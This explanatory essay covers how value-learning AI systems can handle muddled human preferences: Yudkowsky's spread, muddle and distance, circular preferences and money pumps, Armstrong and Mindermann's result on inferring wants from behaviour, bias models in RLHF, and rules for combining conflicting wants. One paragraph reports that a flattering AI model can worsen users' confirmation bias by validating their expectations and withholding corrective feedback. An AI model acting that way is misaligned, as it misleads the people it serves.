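# Muddled wants: how value-learning systems can handle preferences that conflict or undermine themselves

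## What it means for wants to be muddled

A value-learning system is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that infers what a person wants from evidence, such as their choices, their answers to questions or the instructions they type, and acts on the result. The idea arose because a machine does what its program specifies, which may not be what people intended. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which presented a paper Nate Soares wrote for the institute, warned that a formal specification could match human intentions poorly. A system that learns its goals from people might spare its builders from writing those goals down correctly in advance.

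That hope depends on people having wants that a machine can use. Often they do. If someone likes thrillers and dislikes horror, a film service can use that to recommend films. But people also want things that rule each other out, and things they would regret getting. Yudkowsky (2004) used the word "muddle" for both faults in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an essay on what a very powerful AI should do for humanity.

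A preference is a comparison between two options, as when a person would rather have tea than coffee. A utility function represents these comparisons by giving every outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. For example, tea might score 5, coffee 3 and water 1. A system that maximises this function serves tea. If the system is unsure which drink the machine will dispense, it multiplies each drink's score by its probability and adds the results. An even chance of tea or water is therefore worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3, the same as a certain coffee.

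People also have meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how much each should count. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be rid of the craving. The *Ultra-simplified research agenda*, a condensed plan for working out human preferences by machine, lists meta-preferences as something a system must still deal with even after it can model how people think. A person may revise any of these wants through reflection, the process of learning, reasoning and self-examination.

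### Three faults in what people want

Wants are contradictory when one person holds them at the same time and they cannot all be satisfied or do not fit into any consistent order. For example, someone may sincerely want both to accept every invitation from friends and to keep weekends free. A system can still handle this conflict if the person would always put friends first, because it can follow that ranking. The conflict is harder to handle when the person has no such ranking, or puts friends first in one comparison and free weekends first in the next.

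A want is self-undermining if satisfying it makes the person prefer that it had not been satisfied. For example, a reader halfway through a detective novel wants to know who did it, turns to the last page, and immediately wishes they hadn't. A system that looks only at the request will count the spoiled ending as a success. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes judging a course of events by the preferences the person holds at the end of it, and asking whether they would then have preferred some readily available change.

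Reflection can also lead one person to incompatible values. A young woman who is undecided about eating meat might spend a summer on her uncle's farm and conclude that raising animals well is honourable work, or spend it at an animal sanctuary and conclude that killing them is wrong. Each outcome is a reflective version of her, the person she would be after a particular course of reflection. Both versions could give careful reasons for their views, and a system meant to serve "what she would want on reflection" would have two answers and no instruction for choosing between them.

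### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky began with an example involving Fred and two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his words but disappoint him. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in the fuller sense his volition, and finding it means asking what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was. This step from the actual person to a better-informed one is called extrapolation. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later encyclopedia entry on the same proposal, gives a similar example in which a friend asks for orange juice, the refrigerator holds only lemonade, and the helper brings lemonade because the friend would want it if they could see inside.

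Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI would act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish to be, and had grown up farther together. "Our" refers to everybody, and the AI would act only where the resulting wishes agree.

Yudkowsky named three quantities for tracking how extrapolation can go wrong, including spread and muddle. Spread is unpredictability in what the person would want. There is little spread if someone will predictably want a banana tomorrow, or predictably not want one. There is more if they have a 30% chance of wanting one, depending on physical chance, on facts nobody has, or on a calculation too hard to carry out. Muddle covers self-contradiction, inconsistency and cases of "damned if you do and damned if you don't". For example, if the person gets the banana they will not want it, but if they do not get it they will complain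 indignantly that they wanted one.

Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. It is measured from the person's actual decision. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument before the answer looked obvious in hindsight. At a long distance, they would find it "blankly incomprehensible". In Yudkowsky's example of medium distance, Fred has decided to kill a man named Steve. Fred believes he is protecting others, but his real motive is hatred. If his hatred were reduced, he would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

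The woman undecided about meat shows that there can be spread without muddle. Each person she might become after reflection may hold consistent values, but it is hard to predict which of them she would become. Yudkowsky thought that extrapolating further, by taking account of a person's wish to be better, could widen the spread as easily as narrow it.

He called the three quantities "ad hoc" and expected more elegant principles to replace them. The essay gives no formula for any of them and no scale for weighing a little muddle against a lot of distance, so they work best as labels for different kinds of problem.

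Critics of CEV object to the extrapolation itself. *Position* (2026) argues that CEV still judges an answer by what people would want, so applying that test requires solving the whole extrapolation problem. *Positive Alignment* (2026) declines to assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint. Yudkowsky did not quite assume this either, since he allowed that humanity might turn out to want nothing coherent. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) raises an objection more relevant to muddled wants, which is that CEV treats the idealised state as a truer picture of human values than the messy preferences people express now. If idealising those preferences is also what removes their contradictions, the consistent values that result may come more from the process than from the person.

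### Muddle and its neighbours

The Fred who asks for the wrong box is ignorant, but his wants are in good order, and learning that the diamond is in box B would correct his request. Yudkowsky also described a muddled Fred, who lacks the same fact but adamantly refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong. He would still be indignant and bewildered to find box A empty. His wants don't let a helper use the missing fact, because giving him box A would anger him and giving him box B would overrule his refusal to consider it.

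A person can also be unsure of a want that is consistent. Many value-learning methods infer wants from behaviour using inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates a reward function from a person's actions. A reward function scores actions much as a utility function scores outcomes. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, studied people who are still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. In one of their models, the viewer picks option *a* with a probability proportional to exp(β·R̂(*a*)), where R̂ is the viewer's current estimate of how rewarding each option is and β sets how reliably they pick what they rate highly. Over time, R̂ approaches a true reward function, R\*.

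Even so, the inference is hard. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a looser model, which assumes only that the learner's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero. They proved that an observer can then learn which action is best but has no general guarantee of recovering the full set of scores. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that people care about much more than their actions can show, so a system has to predict the rest from a limited sample. In all this work, though, the inference has a definite right answer. When a person's preferences contradict each other, no single R\* reproduces them all, however much a system observes.

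Ordinary changes of mind are a separate case. Someone who took sugar in their tea for twenty years and now takes none has held two rankings, one after the other, and neither contradicts itself. Such changes still raise the question of how to choose rationally when one's preferences might change, which is the subject of the last part of Strohmaier and Messerli's book *Preference Change*. With a self-undermining want, the person turns against the thing because they got it.

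Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, usefully separates the normative problem of deciding what an AI should aim at, the epistemic problem of finding out what people want, and the dynamic problem of a target that moves. Fred's ignorance and the film viewer's uncertainty are epistemic problems, and the tea drinker's change is a dynamic one. Contradictory wants are mostly a normative problem, because someone could have a complete record of a contradiction and still not know what to do about it. Großmann draws the sweeping conclusion from such difficulties that alignment with human values is not well defined, but grants that inconsistency does not stop anyone from building useful systems.

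Muddle is also distinct from disagreement between people. If one flatmate wants the window open and the other wants it shut, each knows exactly what they want. Yudkowsky used "coherence" to mean agreement across many people's extrapolated wishes, and he gave muddled wishes less weight when assessing it. He suggested that a strong, unmuddled preference of 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60%.

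### Why a maximising system gets stuck

The clearest contradiction is a cycle, in which a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A, which would make A's number higher than itself. A system also can't do without the numbers and just pick the best option, if "best" means that no available option is preferred to it, because each of the three has another that the person prefers.

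A sensible person can have preferences that form such a circle. Gustafsson (2022) gives an example in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a philosophical study of what rational preferences must look like. A coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in those cases prefers less sugar for the sake of health. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three because it is sweeter. The drinker therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

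The same book opens with a professor in 1955 who loses money because of such a circle. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, contract B an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor starts with A, and the dean charges $20 for each swap.

| Swap | Why the professor agrees | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|
| A for C | Much better pay | $20 |
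| C for B | More prestige for slightly less pay | $40 |
| B for A | More prestige for slightly less pay | $60 |

The professor now holds the original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the cycle. Philosophers call this a money pump.

An obvious reply is that a sensible person would foresee the loss. Suppose that only the last swap carries a fee and that the person knows all three offers beforehand. They know that if they trade C for B, they will then pay to trade B for A. They prefer keeping C to ending up with A minus the fee, so they accept C, refuse B and keep their money.

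*Money-Pump Arguments* answers with a different order of offers. The person starts with A, and the first offer is to pay the fee, keep A and receive no more offers. If they refuse, they are offered B in exchange for A, and if they refuse that, they are offered C in exchange for A. They would accept the last offer because they prefer C to A. Foreseeing this, they would accept B at the second offer, since they prefer B to C. Refusing to pay at the start would therefore leave them with B, and they prefer A to B by more than the fee, so they pay. Foresight, which let them avoid the earlier scheme, here leads them to pay for A when they could have kept it for free by refusing all three offers.

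A value-learning system could run into the same trouble with no dean to exploit it. For example, an assistant might be allowed to rebook a trip, at $20 a change, whenever its owner prefers another hotel. If it compares hotels two at a time and the owner's preferences run in a circle, each rebooking looks like an improvement and the fees add up. A utility function can also fail when preferences are incomplete. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning that they share no common measure. A person may then leave some pairs of options unranked without considering them equal, and assigning each option a single number would impose comparisons the person hasn't made.

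A person with muddled wants can still be helped. Arbital gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, and notes that experiments in behavioural economics have found such circular preferences. A helper could offer all three toppings at once and see which the person takes, or work out which they would enjoy most. It could also let them choose and only make sure that the pizza is not poisonous, or ask what they would request after learning that their preferences are circular. Any of these would be better than refusing to serve them because they have no utility function. But these approaches may lead to different toppings, and the person's choices between pairs do not determine which approach to use.

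## Telling a conflict of wants from a mistake

Suppose a woman sets her alarm for six every evening so that she can go running, then switches it off every morning and sleeps until eight. An assistant that controls the alarm has to choose between three explanations that all fit her behaviour. She may want to run but have trouble getting up, in which case switching off the alarm is a mistake and a louder alarm would help. She may want to sleep and set the alarm out of guilt, which would make setting it the mistake. Or she may really want both, and then the assistant has to reconcile two wants rather than correct a mistake.

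### Why behaviour fits too many explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) examines how far behaviour alone can show whether a person has conflicting wants or is making a mistake. The paper models a person as a reward function, R, which represents what they want, and a planner, p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's good sense and biases. The person's policy, π, is what they would do in every situation, and a planner and reward function fit the person if p(R) = π.

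Very different pairs can fit the same policy. Applied to the woman with the alarm, three of Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs look like this:

| Planner | Reward function | What would be true of her |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational: picks the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever she does in each situation, 0 for anything else | She wants the alarm on at night and off in the morning, and never makes a mistake |
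| Perfectly anti-rational: picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She gets every choice wrong |
| Indifferent: produces the same behaviour whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |

An assistant that accepted the first row would leave her routine alone. If it accepted the second, it would reverse everything she does, and if it accepted the third, it would have no reason to do anything.

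More observation cannot separate these pairs, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the system already knows the whole policy. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with physics. If two physical theories make identical predictions, no data can favour one over the other, but this does no harm because either theory will do for making predictions. The assistant can already predict that the woman will switch off the alarm, but it also has to decide whether to make that harder for her.

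The problem extends beyond the table. Any reward function fits any policy, because one can always define a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is the gap between the best result a system could have achieved and the result it did achieve. Whatever the system does, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible, and the system cannot rule out that reward function from behaviour alone.

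### Why the simplest explanation is not the right one

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. The simplest account of the woman that fits the evidence might be a sensible one, and a system could then find it by searching for short programs.

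They argue against this by pointing out that any fitting pair contains the whole policy, since running p on R produces π, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. But someone who has a program for the policy needs only a few more lines to write the pairs in the table. For the fully rational pair, one line gives a score of 1 to the action in the policy and another picks the action with the highest score. These strange pairs are therefore close to the simplest possible.

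A believable pair needs much more information, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each choice. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts a person's judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A believable planner would need the right size of this effect for each person and product. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and a person's assessment of their own values can change with the order of the questions. This part of the argument is qualitative, and Armstrong and Mindermann present its conclusion as a conjecture.

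They also have a shorter argument that doesn't depend on the conjecture. Suppose a system has found the believable pair, in which the woman wants to be fit and lapses in the morning. We can build a second pair by reversing the sign of her reward function and changing the planner so that it reverses the sign of any reward function before using it. The two reversals cancel out, so the new pair produces exactly the same behaviour and is only slightly longer to write down. But under this pair, she wants to be as unfit as possible. A preference for simplicity therefore gives almost no help in choosing between a person's wants and their exact opposite.

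Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the believable pair is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs. They also tried measures that count running time, and the indifferent pair still scored as simple. The result is convincing for a system that starts with no assumptions about how people think. In practice designers always supply some, and the result means that these assumptions affect the answer however much data the system collects.

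### Assumptions that restore an answer

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredients normative assumptions. These are beliefs that nobody can derive from observation alone, about which wants are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must already share many of them, because they routinely judge each other irrational and often agree in those judgments.

One such assumption concerns what goes on inside the person. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. He probably doesn't, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he has the tens. For this hand, the reward functions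 for these two motives are exact opposites. Observers who could inspect the procedure Alice used could see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But they would first have to know which part of her brain represents Bob's manner, and that takes further assumptions.

Another approach is to assume that people's errors follow a particular pattern, such as the Boltzmann rationality used in the earlier model of the film viewer. With an assumption of this type, Abdel Sadek and colleagues could use how often the learner had visited each situation to put an upper limit on the error in the inferred rewards. They acknowledge that the assumption is unrealistic, because a perfect Boltzmann chooser would have to estimate the value of every action perfectly.

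Some decisions also reveal more about a person's preferences than others. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) considers one-off choices between two options, where the person must trade one type of mistake against another. For example, a doctor who treats a patient whenever the chance of an infection is above 25% acts as if missing an infection were three times as bad as treating a healthy patient, because 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1. Cases with a nearly certain diagnosis reveal little about this trade-off, since almost any doctor would decide them the same way. The paper proves that uncertain cases make preferences easier to identify, and that a system can then recover them exactly even from people who don't decide optimally.

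### Models that build in a known bias

A system that assumes Boltzmann rationality treats mistakes as random slips, which works badly when someone makes the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose a system models the woman as wanting to run, with a 20% chance of slipping on any given morning. Ten slips in a row would have a probability of 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million, so the system would soon infer that she prefers to sleep.

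Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) proposed an early alternative in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They used Bayesian inference, which revises probabilities as evidence comes in, to estimate a person's preferences and specific planning biases at the same time. One of these biases was hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value steeply at first and more slowly as the delay grows. A common formula divides the reward by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* measures impatience.

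Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the extra sleep is worth 6 at six in the morning, the run is worth 10 at eight, and *k* is 1 per hour. At ten the previous evening, the sleep counts for 6/9 = 0.67 and the run for 10/11 = 0.91, so the woman sets the alarm. At six, the sleep counts for 6 and the run for 10/3 = 3.3, so she switches it off. One unchanging reward function explains both choices. But the formula fits her behaviour equally well if her impatience is part of what she wants, so the assistant still needs a reason to treat the undiscounted 10 and 6 as what she really wants and her impatience as an error.

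Researchers could add more biases to such models, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that any list depends on what psychologists have discovered so far, and a missing bias could lead to wrong inferences. A system could try to learn the biases from data, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result then applies. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests narrowing the possibilities by assuming that people make good use of limited time and attention. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered similar ideas and were doubtful, partly because the approach seems extremely difficult in practice.

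Modelling a bias correctly can be worth the effort. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites earlier work in which a correct model of human irrationality helped a system infer rewards. Mistakes can help because someone who makes fewer of them when more is at stake reveals how much the options differ, while someone who always picks the best option reveals only which one is best.

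Recent work applies these ideas to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train an AI system to produce outputs that people prefer in comparisons. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts β, the assumed reliability of people's choices, where a judgement shows signs of bias, rather than using the usual single value for all judgements. It reports better reward learning even when bias was detected imperfectly. Lowering β makes a choice count as weaker evidence of what the person wants. This correction is modest because it doesn't assume what the person should have chosen.

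*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) studies confirmation bias, in which people learn more from feedback that supports their expectations. It finds that a biased user in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased user in an environment with rescaled rewards. For example, someone who gives praise twice its proper weight could look like an unbiased person who receives twice as much praise. The paper argues that a flattering AI model can make the problem worse by validating the user's expectations and withholding feedback that might have corrected them.

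### An impulsive self and a considered self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, modelled the same conflict in people who use online platforms. They begin with a guest at a party who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it might have been the right choice.

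In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a considered self. After each post or video, the impulsive self carries on to the next one with probability *p*, whatever the considered self wants. The considered self stays interested after each item with probability *q*. While it is interested, it gains an average value *v* from each item and gives up a value *W* by not doing something else. The expected number of items viewed, T, and the expected net value to the considered self, S, are:

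T = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

S = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first part of each formula covers the time when the considered self is interested, and the second part covers the time when impulse alone keeps the user there. If S would be negative, the considered self foresees this and doesn't visit, so both quantities are zero. Here are some invented cases with *v* = 3 and *W* = 1:

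| Content | *p* | *q* | Items viewed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 10 |
| More interesting | 0 | 0.89 | 9 | 18 |
| More tempting | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 6 |
| Much more tempting | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| Too tempting | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that sees users go from viewing five items to viewing nine can't tell whether it has made them better or worse off. If it keeps making its content more tempting, viewing rises until users abruptly quit, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". They assume that the platform is run only to benefit its users, so the harm comes entirely from treating what users do as what they prefer. They don't assume that temptation is always bad, because if more tempting items are also more valuable to the considered self, viewing and value can rise together for a while before they diverge.

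This model gives a clear answer because Kleinberg and colleagues treat the considered self's preferences as the person's actual ones. They acknowledge that one could instead describe the person as having two inconsistent sets of preferences. Their choice is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described. It seems reasonable for someone who regrets an evening of scrolling, but less so for someone whose considered self is anxious and overworked and who rests only on impulse.

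### What Twitter users said they wanted

Researchers can compare impulsive and considered wants by asking people about what they were shown. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did this with 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. At the time, Twitter ranked posts by predicting which ones a user would engage with, for example by replying or lingering. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that this ranking would have shown each participant, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

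Overall, participants rated the tweets from Twitter's ranking slightly higher than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary). For political tweets, they rated Twitter's selection 0.18 standard deviations lower. The tweets Twitter selected were also angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile towards political opponents, by 0.24. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. For political content, people's behaviour therefore conflicted with what they said they wanted, although the differences in ratings were small.

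Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the same tweets, using the ones each participant had said they wanted. It contained less anger and less partisan content, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the participant's political opponents and less hostility towards the participant's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. People's stated wants seem to include a deliberate preference for their own side, so a system that relies on them instead of clicks would replace some biases with others. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and each participant chose from only about twenty tweets.

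A system can also misread a single action. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* found that the feed of X (formerly Twitter) promoted content that conflicted with many users' values, particularly those of Democrats. It suggests that these users reply to posts to object to them, and that the algorithm learns from the replies to show them more such posts. The findings fit this explanation, but the researchers have not yet tested it with a causal experiment. People who know that a feed learns from them may also click strategically, which makes their behaviour even harder to interpret.

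### Showing people their own inconsistency

A system could show the person the contradiction and let them decide which choice was a mistake, instead of guessing. Economists have tested this with axioms, which are rules that consistent choices should follow. One is transitivity, which rules out circular preferences.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked participants which of six axioms they wanted their choices to follow. Their answers could affect what they were paid. For example, if someone accepted transitivity and chose A over B and B over C, the researchers could apply the axiom to choose A over C for them and pay them based on that choice. Participants then chose between lotteries with prizes of up to $30, in problems designed to tempt them into breaking the axioms. Finally, the researchers showed participants where their choices conflicted with an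 axiom they had accepted. Participants could change their choices, reject the axiom, do some of both, or leave the conflict in place.

Nielsen and Rehbeck report that participants accepted each axiom about 85% of the time and that 60% of them accepted all six. The percentages in their appendix are consistent with about 110 participants. To check whether participants would agree with any rule they saw, the researchers included a reversed version of each axiom, and participants accepted these only about 10% of the time. Participants who accepted an original axiom broke it about as often as those who preferred to choose for themselves.

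When participants saw the conflicts, they changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom in 47% of cases and rejected the axiom in 13%. In just over a third of cases, they left the conflict in place while still saying they wanted to follow the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck concluded in a 2019 working paper that most of the violations in their sample were mistakes. In the published version, they claim only that violations can be mistakes, which fits the 47% figure better.

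Other experiments have found people less willing to revise. They use a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, which often has this form:

- **First choice:** $1 million for certain, or an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- **Second choice:** an 11% chance of $1 million, or a 10% chance of $5 million.

Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. Suppose each choice is a draw from 100 tickets. In the first choice, 89 of the tickets pay $1 million whichever option the person picks, and in the second those 89 pay nothing either way. The other 11 tickets offer the same prizes in both choices. The statistician Leonard Savage held that people should ignore outcomes that are the same whatever they choose, a rule called the sure-thing principle, and this pair of choices breaks it. Savage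 once reversed one of his own preferences to fit his theory and wrote that he had "corrected an error."

Slovic and Tversky (1974), in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, gave a small group hypothetical problems of this type, along with arguments about how to answer them. People disagreed about which answer was rational. Some changed their minds after reading an argument, but the arguments did not generally persuade people to accept Savage's principle. Humphrey and Kruse (2024), in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, repeated the test with 147 participants and real payments, and also found that people kept violating the principle after hearing the case for it.

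The method may explain part of the difference. Nielsen and Rehbeck presented axioms in the abstract, before people had made choices to defend. They also tested several axioms besides independence, which is closely related to Savage's principle. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts this approach with Humphrey and Kruse's, and notes that some people may break an axiom deliberately because they consider their choice rational. If so, the axiom could be a poor standard for choice.

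For a value-learning system, these experiments are good evidence that people disown some of their choices once they see the conflict, but weaker evidence about which preferences are true. Nielsen and Rehbeck assume that revised choices are closer to what people want to express, because people make them with more information. But in a shorter online experiment, they found that people who scored lower on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to revise their choices to fit the axiom. Some of these revisions may reflect deference to a rule more than careful thought. The stakes were also small sums of money, and someone who corrects a choice between lotteries may be much less willing to let a rule settle whether to move closer to an ageing parent.

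### Whether a consistent chooser lies underneath

All of these methods remove errors in the hope that what remains will be consistent. *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) challenges that hope. It argues that much of behavioural economics pictures a person as a perfectly consistent chooser inside a faulty psychological shell, and tries to work out what that chooser would want if the shell didn't interfere. But psychology gives no reason to expect that such a chooser exists.

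For example, someone in a cafeteria might take cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when that is at the front. This person knows what both foods are and has made no error in reasoning. They find whichever food they see first more appealing. Better information and unlimited intelligence might not remove that effect, and we have no basis for saying which arrangement reveals what they really want.

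Research on how preferences form supports the objection. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* cites work in which people formed preferences while researchers were asking about them. Asking about a want may therefore create it, in which case a system that searches for a person's hidden reward function may be searching for one that doesn't exist.

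The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied to Infante and colleagues that correcting mistakes doesn't require an inner chooser. If someone reaches for a glass of poison thinking it is water, a helper can stop them without a theory of their complete preferences. Nielsen and Rehbeck similarly define a mistake narrowly, as violating an axiom in a way the person would not maintain after understanding both the axiom and their choices. This definition doesn't depend on where the mistake came from.

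*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* raises a version of the objection against its own method, asking what it means to recover a "true" preference that the person didn't express. It responds by reinterpreting choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This limits the damage a system could do but doesn't fully answer the objection, because researchers needed a standard of rationality to classify those choices as errors.

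The replies work best for mistakes that the person would recognise, such as a false belief or a slip they would take back. They work much less well for the cafeteria customer, and the woman with the alarm could be either kind of case. If she says in the evening and again after a full night's sleep that she wishes she had got up, the assistant has fair grounds to treat the morning choice as a lapse. If she defends the run in the evening and the sleep in the morning, knowing that she does both, calling either one a mistake would be the assistant's judgement and not hers.

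## Combining contradictory wants into one ranking

Suppose a man choosing where to live wants both quiet and excitement. He has tried living with and without each, and neither want looks like a mistake. A system that helps him find a home has to accept both wants and still rank the available places, and the ranking depends on the rule it uses to combine them.

### Building a utility function from small comparisons

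Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the Occam's razor paper, outlined a procedure in 2019 for combining contradictory wants into one ranking. It starts from partial preferences, which are comparisons that a person makes in their mental model between situations that differ in one respect. Examples are wanting to be rich rather than poor, and not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of being mugged. Each partial preference has a strength, which later helps to set its weight.

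To find these comparisons, the system must first work out which parts of the person's mental model stand for "rich" or "alley". Armstrong suggests checking whether the state of those parts predicts facts about the world. People have very few comparisons in mind at any moment, so the system would also count the answers they would give to short hypothetical questions. The questions have to be short because a long conversation can create new preferences instead of revealing existing ones. Armstrong presents treating these inner comparisons as what the person wants as a normative assumption. This assumption avoids the Occam's razor result because two people who behave identically can have different mental models.

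The second step extends the comparisons to all outcomes. The system groups similar partial preferences and generalises each group, so a fear of mugging might become a dislike of violence and theft in any possible world. Some wants are harder to generalise. Extending a wish for happy conscious beings to every possible world, for example, requires a way of telling which physical systems are conscious. Armstrong agrees that standard machine learning cannot yet do that, and he assigns the problem to the first step, where the system works out what the person's concepts refer to.

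The system then puts the extended preferences on a common scale. It could use a general formula or look for cases where the person already trades one want against another. Armstrong would give less weight to preferences about extreme situations, such as what to do if plants were conscious, because familiar concepts may break down there. Finally, the system multiplies each preference by its weight and adds the results, with meta-preferences adjusting some of the weights. Armstrong doesn't expect contradictions to cause much trouble at this point, because a compromise is almost always available. For example, someone with both altruistic and violent urges might do charity work and play aggressive online games.

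The result is a utility function. Armstrong wants one because he thinks utility functions are much more stable than other kinds of preference in a system that can modify itself. He also expects human preferences to become fixed before long, and would rather build a stable combination deliberately than let an unstable one change until it settles. In addition, a utility function is easier to transfer between agents or situations. Armstrong acknowledges that the procedure constructs this function. He hopes that the many possible ways of filling in the details would all avoid disasters, partly because the sum includes the person's general wants, such as not killing everyone.

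*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* is sympathetic to the aim but argues that the plan has too many hand-designed parts. In image recognition, it points out, large models with plenty of computing power overtook systems built from hand-designed features. It also suggests that much of the difficulty may lie in extracting the partial preferences. Human wants appear at a particular level of description, more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics. A system trained only to predict people would tend towards lower-level descriptions, in which wants are hard to locate. This worry is serious because extraction is the first step and all the later steps depend on it.

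### Adding scores and multiplying them

The last step also needs care, as some invented scores for the man's options show. The "product" columns use the Nash product, which John Nash proposed in 1950 for bargaining between two people. It multiplies together the two sides' gains compared with having no agreement. Here the two sides are the man's two wants, and their gains are measured from zero.

| Place | Quiet | Excitement | Sum | Product | Sum, quiet tripled | Product, quiet tripled |
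|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monastery | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| City | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Town | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 48 |

Adding the scores puts the town last, while multiplying them puts it first. If the system measures quiet in units a third as large, every quiet score triples. The monastery then goes from tying for the highest sum to clearly having it, but the town still has the highest product.

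Adding the scores assumes that one point of quiet is worth one point of excitement, so someone has to justify the size of the points. It also ignores balance, since a total of 10 counts the same whether it comes from one want or both. Armstrong hopes that compromises will emerge from the sum, but this happens only when a compromise has the highest total. A town that scored 6 on each want would win with 12, but the compromise town in this example does not win.

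Multiplying the scores requires a zero point for quiet and one for excitement, but no exchange rate between them. In a negotiation between two people, the zero point is what each gets if the talks fail. Two wants in one person have no such clear zero point. Suppose the man's alternative to these three places is sleeping in his car, which scores −10 on both scales. Measured from there, the monastery offers gains of 20 in quiet and 10 in excitement, the city 10 and 20, and the town 14 and 14. The products are 200, 200 and 196, so the town comes last. Moving the zero point doesn't change the ranking by sum, because it adds the same 20 points to every place's total.

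Armstrong suggests another rule for preferences about what sort of person one is, which he considers more fragile than preferences about the world. The rule is a smoothed minimum, which scores an option roughly by how well it satisfies the want it serves worst. The plain minimum gives the town 4 and the other places 0. Taking the minimum protects a want from complete neglect, but like adding, it requires measuring wants on a common scale.

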